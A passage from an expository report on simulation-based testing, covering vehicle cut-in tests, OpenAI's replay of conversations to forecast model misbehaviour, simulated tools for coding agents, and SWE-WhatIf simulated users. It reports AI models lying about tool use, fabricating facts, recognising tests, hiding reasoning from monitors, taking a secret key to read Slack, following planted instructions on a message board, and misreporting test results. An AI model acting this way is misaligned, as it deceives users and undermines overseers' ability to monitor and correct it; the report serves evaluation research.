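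The other driver can make just as large a difference. In the calculation above, that driver keeps a constant speed. If the simulated driver accelerates at 2 m/s² from the moment of cutting in, the closing speed after 0.5 seconds is 9 m/s and 5.25 metres remain. The test vehicle then needs to brake at only

$$\frac{9^2}{2 \times 5.25} - 2 \approx 5.7 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

Some real drivers would accelerate like this, but others would keep their speed or brake for traffic ahead. If all the simulated drivers accelerate, the 10,000 runs provide little evidence about the dangerous cases, however accurately the simulator models the brakes. An assessor could ask the manufacturer to run the same cut-ins with drivers who do not accelerate. The draft UN guidance in GlobalAutoRegs would support this request because it lets assessors ask for tests with different initial conditions and parameter ranges if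 the simulator can handle them.

### Flexible requirements or fixed thresholds

OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers, praised the UN rules for bridging the two agreements and different systems of certification, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This matters to companies that want to sell the same vehicle both in countries that require approval before sale and in countries that do not. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir also approves of rules that do not depend on a particular technology or use, and expects them to prevent the fragmented approaches that have caused developers extra work.

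The European Commission gives a more technical reason in its regulation: driving systems and simulators vary too much for a narrow framework. The cut-in example supports this, because a delay of 0.2 seconds amounts to two metres at a closing speed of 10 m/s, but only 28 cm for a car parking at walking pace. The same timing tolerance would be too loose for one test or needlessly strict for the other. This is a good argument for different thresholds in different tests, but a weaker one for letting each manufacturer choose its own.

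The case for fixed thresholds comes partly from simulated crash tests, an older use of simulation. In *Simulation Credibility* (2026), the Czech engineering company SVS FEM traces the credibility assessment to a NASA standard and considers it universal, but lists defined performance indicators among the things still missing for the approval of simulated crash tests. Without agreed indicators, two assessors can look at the same difference between simulation and reality and reach opposite decisions. SVS FEM makes this point about car structures in crashes, but it applies at least as well to simulated traffic, where there is less agreement on what to measure.

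Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for car buyers, already uses a more standardised procedure for driver assistance. Under *Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), manufacturers compare simulated and physical tests using defined indicators, which they calculate with Euro NCAP's own scripts. They then predict their cars' results in simulation, and Euro NCAP physically tests a random selection of the cases. An approval authority could do the same with some of the 10,000 cut-ins.

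This would work well for braking and sensors, because a track test can repeat the same situation, but not for human reactions, because people's responses vary and nobody can safely force unsuspecting drivers into thousands of near-collisions. A minimum realism score would not guarantee good reactions either. Regulators could instead prescribe a common test in which the test vehicle leaves its recorded path, as in ReactSim-Bench, and require manufacturers to compare the simulated reactions with data from human drivers in similar conflicts.

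## OpenAI's deployment simulation: replaying conversations with an unreleased model

Like developers of driving software, developers of language models need to know how often a new version will do something wrong in ordinary use before anyone has used it. OpenAI now estimates this by using the unreleased model to replay recorded conversations. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced the method in June. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full and compares its forecasts with what happened after several releases.

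Most pre-release tests use prompts that people wrote by hand or chose because earlier models failed on them. These tests show how a model handles difficult prompts, but they poorly predict how often it will fail after release, because the prompts don't match the mix of requests users send.

### One new reply per conversation

The log is a conversation between a user and a model already in service. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations and keep only the prefix, which is the conversation up to and including the chosen message. The candidate model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Another language model, the grader, then checks each reply for a fixed list of known kinds, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations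 with the new model and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues write $X \to Y$ for model $X$ replying to prefixes from model $Y$. For each category of misbehaviour $c$, the method relies on the approximation

$$r_c(X \to Y) \approx r_c(X),$$

where the left side is the rate in the simulation and the right side is the rate once $X$ is in service.

This is an open-loop test. It ends with the candidate's reply, before the user can react, so it uses no logged messages that the reply would have changed. But the prefix still reflects the old model's behaviour, a weakness that open-loop driving tests share. Suppose a user asks how to open a lock, the old model refuses twice, and the user then explains that it is his own front door. The candidate is tested on its reply to that third message, even if it would have helped at once and the conversation would never have reached that point. A model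 that flatters people might also draw them into long conversations of a kind that the old logs hardly contain.

In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns. That is plausible for average rates, because the sampled messages come from all stages of a conversation, but less certain for harms that build up over many messages, such as emotional dependence. OpenAI also tests emotional dependence separately, with simulated users who respond.

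### Twenty categories and two sets of forecasts

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying information first. The study excluded enterprise customers, developers using OpenAI's API, and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

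They tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or instructions for violent crime. The other nine mostly concern honesty, such as whether the model invents tool results or falsely claims to be working in the background. For these nine, the grader also reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it replies. For example, a false statement counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew it was false.

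The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the following day, so the outcomes could not influence the April forecasts. Those forecasts came too late to inform the release decision.

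### Predicting the direction of change

These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
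| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues first tested whether the method could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with a set of difficult prompts, taken from real conversations, that OpenAI already used for its safety reports. These prompts cover only nine of the content categories. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation got 84% of such changes right.

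Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremism. No model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the comparison predicted no change each time. Without extremism, the simulation is right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven, and the difference comes entirely from two forecasts about violent wrongdoing. The ties on extremism are still a weakness of the difficult prompts, since a test that every model passes cannot predict a change. But the evidence that the simulation has a large advantage is weaker than it looks from the percentages.

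### Predicting the rate

OpenAI reports that the forecasts of the rates themselves were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes on a logarithmic scale was 0.91, across 60 pairs from three releases.

Much of that correlation comes from stable differences between categories. Sexual content is always far more common than extremism, so even a forecast of no change correlates well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

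The main registered test compared the simulation with that assumption. It scored each forecast by the probability the forecast gave to the observed number of cases, then averaged the scores across categories. The simulation did not do better overall (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two-thirds of the time.

Common behaviours count most in this score. The simulation gained most on lying about tools, where it correctly predicted a large increase, and lost about as much on fabricated facts. Most of its remaining deficit comes from calculator hacking, explained below.

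The April forecasts initially looked better, with a p-value of 0.20. The researchers then found that they had miscopied one of GPT-5.2's rates, which had made the no-change assumption look worse than it was. They also corrected an error in the forecasts from the difficult prompts. The simulation still beat those forecasts (p = 0.047), but by less than before. The team does not treat this result as confirmatory because it made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

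Williams and colleagues emphasise the 11 categories in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was closer to the real rate than the no-change assumption in eight of these, but in only three of the other nine categories. Large changes matter most for a release, but a developer does not know in advance which rates will change. Selecting categories this way also guarantees that a no-change forecast is wrong by at least that factor in each of them.

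For GPT-5.4, the forecast differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the direction was right in five. The direction results earlier in this section compare two simulated rates, which should be more reliable because errors that affect both partly cancel.

### Errors from the simulator and errors from the prefixes

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

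After the release, the researchers could divide each error into two parts:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}.$$

The first factor compares GPT-5.4's simulated replies to its own users with its real replies to them. The model and the source of the conversations are the same, so a difference beyond sampling noise points to the simulation environment as the cause. This is the same check as re-running a stretch of driving in which nobody took over from the software. The second factor keeps the model and the environment fixed and changes only where the prefixes come from.

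Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking forecast. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live service, which they say they have since fixed. Errors from the environment and the old prefixes can also cancel out. If the environment halves a rate and the old prefixes double it, the forecast looks perfect despite both errors.

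This analysis needs conversations with the new model, so it cannot correct a forecast before the release. A developer can run the first check on the previous model, but a fault may affect only the new one.

The prefixes also go out of date. In the typical category, rates varied more from week to week while a single model was in service than from one model to the next, although OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during that time. Williams and colleagues conclude that the most recent conversations are probably the best source of prefixes.

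Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can discover new faults. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found it when they later audited a simulated release of that model. It was the only significant new misbehaviour they knew of in ChatGPT during the period. They call this limited evidence because it rests on one fairly common behaviour.

### Public conversations as a substitute

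Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The people in these conversations got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their anonymised chats. Three newer models each wrote a new final reply to 100,000 of the conversations.

Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable to settle a close comparison.

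Outsiders usually cannot read a model's chain of thought either. Without it, the average error for the honesty categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. WildChat therefore seems good enough to tell common failures from rare ones. It may work less well for other companies' models, since all its conversations come from ChatGPT and the study checked the forecasts only against OpenAI's traffic.

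### Whether the model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways with GPT-5.2. They showed complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched the chain of thought for statements that the model was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", their term for reasoning about how someone would grade or monitor it.

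| Sign of awareness | Real traffic | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy identifies a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The reasoning considers grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

Simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic on all three measures. On the first measure, OpenAI reports 5.1% for simulated conversations, almost the same as for real ones.

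The separate copy seems to have relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or requests to save the answer in solution.py. Its mistakes on real traffic mostly involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments. A replayed chat contains few such clues because a real person wrote the messages for a real purpose.

The other two measures miss cases where a model recognises a test without writing that down. The first avoids this by asking the model directly. However, a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about the possibility while working.

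### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replay is harder with AI agents, which act through tools. A coding agent may read files, run commands and contact other services hundreds of times before it answers the user. If the candidate runs a command that the old model did not, the log contains no result for it. Rebuilding every outside system as it was at the time may be impossible, and giving the candidate access to live systems could allow the damage that the test is meant to predict. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents under test reached real systems. After one incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring.

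Williams and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate the tools. They used about 120,000 recorded tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work. In the simulation, GPT-5.5 redid the final turn, and another copy of GPT-5.4 supplied the tool results. Each simulated result affects what the agent does next, so in driving terms the tools are reactive counterparts and the turn is a closed-loop test, although the user still does not react.

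The first of the tool simulator's four aids was the original record. If the candidate makes the same call as the old model, the simulator can return the recorded result, and if the call is similar, it can adapt that result. The record also preserves temporary faults, such as a service that failed to respond, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. The record becomes less useful as the candidate's path departs from the recorded one, for the same reason that a driving log does.

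The second aid was a copy of the code from the time of the user's request, kept in an isolated container. The simulator can run commands there if they don't need a network or other outside system. If the candidate changes a function and runs the project's tests, the simulator can return the real results instead of guessing them.

The third was a searchable database of tool calls and results from other conversations. If the candidate calls a deployment tool that the old model never used in this task, the simulator can look up the tool's usual output and error messages. The fourth was read-only access to network services. The simulator can read web pages and shared documents, but it cannot send messages or delete files.

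To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the real and simulated versions of the same final turn and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had no aids and in 49.5% when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each of the aids they tested helped on its own, and the gains appeared to add up.

The judge may have based its choices partly on differences between GPT-5.4's and GPT-5.5's working habits, not only on the tools, because the two versions came from different agents. The researchers alternated between improving the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, which makes the test harder than one with an untrained judge, but a stronger model might still detect more.

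A simulated result can also look realistic but be wrong. If the candidate tries to delete a cloud database, a message that the deletion succeeded would look realistic even if the real service would have refused, and the candidate's next step could depend on which message it gets. Generated street images have the same problem. A better check than realism is to have GPT-5.4 redo its own tasks in simulation and compare how often it misbehaves there with how often it did in the real tasks. The two rates were similar, and OpenAI describes them as just about within the error bars.

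### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has used the method for several later releases and publishes the results in its system cards, the safety reports it releases with new models. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 conversations and warned that changes in traffic and in its own processing made the estimates imperfect.

In the card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, the version it simulated, would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5. It expected about 40% more disallowed sexual content, up from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and about 40% fewer disallowed replies on mental health. When GPT-5.5 replied to its own users' messages in the simulator, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

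But OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. That check is the main difference between this method and an ordinary test. A developer could still make it by keeping the old graders and running them on the new traffic, even after building better ones.

For internal coding work, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of employees' actual use then found increases of similar size. This supports the method, but the forecast was not based purely on older logs, because some prefixes came from employees' use of a nearly finished GPT-5.6 Sol.

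OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger comparison, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor Astra each redid the final turn of 54,218 internal coding tasks with simulated tools. A monitor flagged 73 severe cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for Astra, a 53% reduction. A case is severe if the model does something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In a similar test on 50,319 tasks, the monitor flagged 42 severe cases for GPT-6 Sol and 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

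The difference between 73 and 34 is unlikely to be due to chance, but Astra also recognised the test more often. Its reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. The judge, now GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook the simulated version for the real one in 42.6% of comparisons, so the simulated tools seem fairly realistic but no longer quite indistinguishable from real ones.

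Leaving out those tasks helps only if the model writes down its suspicions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The monitor relies on that reasoning, so some of the fall in flags could be because misbehaviour became harder to detect. This is more likely for subtle deception than for openly destructive actions, which a monitor can often recognise without the reasoning.

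Astra still showed much less awareness of being tested than it did in some tests that did not start from recorded work. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found this awareness in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence of good alignment. The UK AI Security Institute ran difficult cybersecurity tasks in which language models simulated every tool. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. Using recorded work seems to make a test harder to recognise, even for a model that looks for signs of testing.

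### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

A simulation can find only failures that occur in its sample. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a million is

$$1 - \left(1 - 10^{-7}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-0.1} \approx 9.5\%.$$

About nine times in ten, a million-conversation test would therefore show nothing. To exclude a rate that high with 95% confidence, a developer needs a sample large enough that a clean result would otherwise occur at most 5% of the time:

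$$n \approx \frac{\ln 20}{10^{-7}} \approx 30 \text{ million}.$$

That is more than 20 times the number of conversations in the study. Yet if each reply carried this risk, a service that sends 100 million replies a day would still produce about ten such failures in that time.

OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The minimum rate for discovering new kinds of misbehaviour is higher. For GPT-5.4, the team had about 700,000 real conversations and assumed that its audit would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times. On that assumption, and allowing for up to ten new kinds, the team could rule out only those more common than about one in 35,000. Calculator hacking is the only real example that tests the assumption.

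A larger sample also needs a more accurate grader. If the grader wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless replies, a sample of 30 million produces about 300 false alarms, and people would have to find roughly three real cases among them.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for this afterwards. This is a form of importance weighting, and it stays manageable because it covers only one turn. It could considerably reduce the sample size needed if the developer knows which conversations are risky, but it does not help with a failure that begins with an apparently ordinary request.

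### New abilities and groups of agents

Sampling more old conversations cannot show how a model would behave in situations that the logs do not contain. People ask a model for things they believe it can do, so their requests change when it gains a new ability. Williams and colleagues found that prefixes transferred well between successive GPT-5 models, but they do not claim that this would hold after a sudden change in what a model can do.

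OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a change. During limited internal use, a model built for long-running tasks failed in new ways that existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Logs of shorter tasks would contain few of those opportunities because earlier models stopped sooner.

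Deployment simulation is also hard to extend to groups of agents, because it replays one conversation with one candidate. If a hundred agents can exchange messages, what each one reads depends on what the others write, and conversations with single models don't include those messages. Running a hundred copies of the candidate together would produce these messages, but it would also require a shared environment that responds consistently to all the copies.

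OpenAI has started to build separate tests for this. In one, an agent with a browsing task finds a message board with instructions to do something improper, such as disclose private information. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of samples and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them, while GPT-6 Sol engaged in 26% and followed them in 11%. OpenAI wrote the messages in advance, so these figures do not measure how agents influence one another over time. Its tests also do not cover communication between agents that work for the same user in Codex, which OpenAI had already noticed internally.

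## SWE-WhatIf: replaying coding sessions with a simulated user

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replays a recorded coding session with a new agent. The agent starts from the programmer's original code and first request, and a simulated user built from the recording replies after each of the agent's turns. For AI agents, this is the closest counterpart to a driving log with reactive traffic. OpenAI's deployment simulation, by contrast, stops before the user can answer, so it does not show how a whole session would have gone with another model.

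Resending the recorded messages would cause the same problem as replayed cars. A programmer may have objected that the recorded agent committed a change (saved it to the project's history) too early. If the new agent waits, that objection no longer makes sense.

### Intents, criteria and conditions

One AI agent reads the recording and drafts an "intent model" of the user, a second reviews the draft and a third corrects it. An intent is an outcome or piece of information that the user wanted, such as a fixed bug. Each intent has criteria for what would satisfy the user, such as a fix that does not skip the failing test. It also has conditions for when the user would raise or drop the request, such as another intent being complete, a test failing or the agent reporting a certain fact.

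The median session has six user messages, and its model has five intents, ten criteria and two conditions. Of the 491 intents in the study, 291 have a condition for when the user raises them, but only six have one for when the user drops them. The recordings therefore contain much more evidence about what users ask for next than about when they change their minds.

A criterion can require a particular approach only if the user asked for it or explicitly accepted it. Without this rule, a new agent would lose credit for solving the problem differently, just as planners lose credit in nuPlan's open-loop test for choosing a different lane.

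After each agent turn, a language model judges the agent's messages and tool calls against the criteria and conditions. Fixed rules then update the status of each intent, which is blocked until its conditions hold, then open, then raised once the simulated user mentions it. A language model then chooses among the open and unfinished intents and writes a reply in the user's style. An unmet criterion usually leads to a correction, and a newly met condition allows a new request. The simulated user gives up on a request after four turns without progress.

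### Rebuilding the programmer's code

Each SWE-WhatIf replay starts from the project as it was when the session began and actually runs the agent's commands there, so the test results are real. OpenAI's simulated tools, by contrast, sometimes had to return made-up results.

Most of these environments come from *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which turned recorded sessions into tasks in isolated containers. It kept a session only if the exact version of the code could be recovered and the main result did not depend on private accounts or live services. Only 109 of 11,260 sessions became tasks. Kim and colleagues use 65 of them and add 24 sessions from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of coding sessions. In all 89, the user objected to at least one thing the agent did. The results therefore cover self-contained work with some disagreement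 between user and agent, and leave out jobs such as deploying software to a live server.

### One session, replayed twice

In one recording, the user wants the command "entire explain" to print its help text when someone types an argument without the flag that identifies what the argument refers to. The recorded agent starts changing the code at once, but the user refuses the change and tells it to create a branch (a separate copy of the project's history for the new work) first. After the fix, the user has a second agent review it. That agent approves the change and suggests adding a hint that explains why the help text appears. The user asks for the hint, provided it is a small change.

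The intent model contains the fix, the branch, the review and the hint. The review can come only after the fix, and the hint only after a review that suggests it.

In a replay, the new agent's first version also prints the help text when there is a flag. This breaks a criterion, so the simulated user asks for a correction. The simulated user then requests the review, but the new agent has no tool for starting a second agent, so the simulated user tells it to review the changes itself. The agent approves the fix without suggesting a hint, and the simulated user never asks for one. In another replay, the same agent suggests the hint in its review, and the simulated user asks for it. A fixed script would have asked for the hint both times.

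The complaint about the branch shows a weakness in the simulation, which kept the outcome the user wanted but lost the timing that prompted the complaint. The complaint would not apply to an agent that creates a branch before editing, but the new agent seems to have gone straight to the code, as the recorded one had. Even so, the simulated user's first three replies do not mention a branch. The criteria require only that a branch exists, that it holds the changes, and that the agent commits none of them elsewhere, so an agent can satisfy them after it has finished editing.

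### Agents that repeat or avoid old mistakes

No recording shows how the user would have treated a different agent, so Kim and colleagues test indirectly whether the simulated user adapts to the agent. For each of the 89 sessions, a language model lists the actions the user objected to and writes two sets of instructions, one telling an agent to repeat those actions and the other telling it to avoid them. With a good simulated user, the session should go better for the agent told to avoid them.

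The score combines success with the effort the agent demands:

$$\text{score} = s \times \frac{n_{\text{real}}+1}{n_{\text{sim}}+1}$$

Here $s$ is the percentage of the session's goals that the agent met, according to a language model, and $n_{\text{real}}$ and $n_{\text{sim}}$ are the numbers of messages the real and simulated users sent after the opening request. If the agent meets 80% of the goals with three follow-up messages from the simulated user, and the real user sent five, it scores $80 \times 6/4 = 120$.

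Kim and colleagues compared their simulated user with three others. SWE-Together's simulated user follows a script of the recorded messages, with a condition for sending each one. The one in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) role-plays a developer who reveals requirements gradually and can search the agent's files. Kim and colleagues switched that search off to make the comparison fair, so they did not test the simulator with all its features. The third receives only the list of intents and criteria. All the simulators ran on the same language model.

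| Simulated user | Similarity to real replies | Similarity, reworded sessions | Win rate of the agent that avoids old mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-WhatIf | 49.1 | 45.1 | 66.3% |
| SWE-WhatIf without the user's style | 46.9 | 43.7 | 62.9% |
| SWE-Together | 45.9 | 44.7 | 55.6% |
| SWE-INTERACT | 33.2 | 33.1 | 50.6% |
| List of goals only | 25.6 | 25.2 | 55.1% |

With SWE-WhatIf, the agent that avoided old mistakes won 52 sessions, lost 23 and tied the rest (p = 0.001). With the three other simulators, its win rate was not distinguishable from 50%. But Kim and colleagues only compared each win rate with 50%. They did not test the simulators against each other, and a gap of 11 points between simulators on 89 sessions could still be partly luck.

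A win rate of 100% would not be a sensible target. In one example, the improved agent asks which changes to commit instead of committing everything. The user has to send one message to answer, the same number they would have sent to complain if the agent had committed everything.

SWE-WhatIf and SWE-Together were both built from the replies they had to reproduce, so the 0-to-100 similarity scores do not measure how well they predict unseen behaviour.

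The simulators also made different errors. SWE-Together's simulated user let the agent carry on where the real user had stepped in at least once in 96% of replays, compared with 6% for SWE-WhatIf's. Part of this difference is deliberate, because SWE-Together's simulated user stays silent by default when no recorded message fits. SWE-WhatIf's most common error, which occurred in 52% of replays, was to ask for work the real user had never requested, such as another run of the tests.

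### Five models on the same sessions

Kim and colleagues then replayed 58 sessions once with each of five models, using the same agent software.

| Model | Goals met | Simulated user's messages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.3% | 6.4 | 81.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.1% | 6.7 | 78.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 6.3 | 77.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 57.9% | 6.2 | 71.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 7.1 | 66.2 |

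Kimi K3 met slightly more goals than GPT-6 Luna but scored five points lower because it needed more messages.

The order agrees fairly well with Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions. The rank correlation is 0.80, compared with 0.60 for SWE-Together's leaderboard and 0.53 for DeepSWE, a benchmark without users. But five models form only ten pairs, so reversing the order of one pair is enough to account for the difference between 0.80 and 0.60.

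The best model depended on the user. GPT-6 Sol ranked first in the 35 sessions where no request depended on something that came up during the work. In the other 23, at least one request did, for instance because a review suggested a further change, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked first while GPT-6 Sol ranked fourth. GPT-6 Sol also led in the 26 sessions with a detailed opening request, and Claude Opus 5.5 led in the 32 with a brief one. These groups are small and each model had one attempt per session, so the exact ranks could easily change. A test that gives all the requirements at the start would not reveal such differences.

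### Sixteen people replay their own sessions

In the user study, 16 people each supplied one of their own recorded sessions. They predicted how three named agents would rank on part of it, read the three replays without knowing which agent was which, and ranked them again. Fourteen changed their ranking, including ten who changed their first choice. Twelve said they had learned that a smaller, cheaper model was enough for their session.

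The changes are weaker evidence than they seem, because if the participants had ranked the unnamed agents at random, about 13 of the 16 would have changed their ranking and about 11 would have changed their first choice. The replays may have corrected poor predictions, or the second ranking may have been mostly noise. Replaying each session again with the same agents would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

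The participants' opinions of their simulated selves are more informative. They marked 49% of the replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Thirteen of the 16 agreed that the simulated user made requests and reacted as they would. Three said it kept insisting on something they would have let go. One simulated user kept asking for a live test after the agent had explained that it had no network access. The replays stopped after three replies, and the simulated user gives up only after four turns without progress, so it could not have dropped the request.

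These environments were also less complete than the ones in the main test. Kim and colleagues rebuilt them from the files that the recorded agent had read or written, and they had no installed dependencies or network access. An agent that normally runs the program to check its work would have been at a disadvantage.

### How the assumptions could favour one agent

Kim and colleagues state that the simulated user does not react when the recording has no relevant evidence. Suppose a new agent fixes the bug but also rewrites a configuration file that the recorded agent left alone. The simulated user says nothing, though a real one might object, and the list of goals covers only what the user asked for. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to an agent. The agent had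 gone beyond the request in 10.2% of those episodes.

This silence favours agents that make new mistakes over those that repeat the recorded agent's. In SWE-chat, the largest source of SWE-Together's tasks, Claude models wrote about 95% of the replies whose model Tang and colleagues could identify. The complaints in the logs are therefore mostly about older Claude models, which should put newer Claude models with the same habits at a disadvantage. This bias cannot explain why two Claude models came first. An opposite bias might, because some criteria come from work that users accepted, and Claude models did most of that work too.

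The simulated user is also meant to request only what the real user requested. People who work with a capable agent often ask for more once the first task is done, but here every agent gets the same list of requests. This probably understates the lead of the strongest agents and gives no credit for a good suggestion that the user would have taken up. It can also inflate the score of an agent that takes an unusual route. If the agent's work never triggers a recorded request, the simulated user sends fewer messages and the score rises, even if a real user would have asked for something else. In practice, the simulated user breaks the rule in 52% of replays by making extra requests, and their effect depends on which agents prompt them.

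Finally, the simulated user reads the full record of the agent's tool calls and their results, which a real person might only skim. If an agent reports that all tests pass when one has failed, the simulated user sees the failure and asks for a fix, which adds one message to the session. A real user might believe the report and end up with broken code. The simulation can therefore overrate agents that report their work inaccurately, a problem in 22.6% of Tang and colleagues' episodes. It also underrates agents that explain problems clearly.

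SWE-WhatIf also assumes that the recorded users acted only through the conversation and accepted whatever they did not object to. Baumann and colleagues found that developers deleted about 30% of agent-written code instead of committing it. Developers must have deleted some of that code without complaining in the chat, so the intent model may treat rejected work as accepted.

### What one recording can support

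These limits are worth accepting because a tester can trace the simulated user's behaviour to a recording, which would be impossible with a freely invented user. Each criterion and condition refers to recorded events. If the simulated user asks for a hint, the tester can find the review that prompted the request and the recorded message it came from. If an agent scores surprisingly low, the tester can check whether it broke one of the user's real requirements or the simulator misjudged it.

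Basing a simulated user on the log can also preserve too much of the original user's behavior, since someone who was annoyed with a poor agent might have been pleasant to a better one. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately made such annoyance a fixed trait, so that simulated users stayed critical even of agents that met the requirements. This lowered agreement with a reference ranking of agents by 0.06. SWE-WhatIf reduces the risk by linking dissatisfaction to particular outcomes instead of the user's character.

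The missing reactions are harder to supply because an intent model draws on one person in one session, while Waymo's models of surprised drivers draw on many people in many conflicts. Other users' sessions could show how people usually react to a rewritten configuration file, but the reaction would no longer be traceable to the person in the log. A direct test would compare the simulated replies with the original programmers' own replies to a new agent. Participants in the user study judged replies that the simulator had already written, which makes it easy to accept a plausible message and overlook a missing objection.

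## Simulated customers, and tests of whether simulated users are accurate

Companies that use AI agents for customer service have the same problem as testers of coding agents, and the messages they replay are often much shorter. Suppose a recorded agent asked a customer whether it should send her new card to her home address, and she answered "yes". If a new agent instead asks whether she wants to cancel the card, replaying her "yes" cancels the card. A reply such as "that one" makes no sense if the new agent has listed the options in a different order. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta uses a language model to play the customer instead.

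### Instructions for a simulated customer

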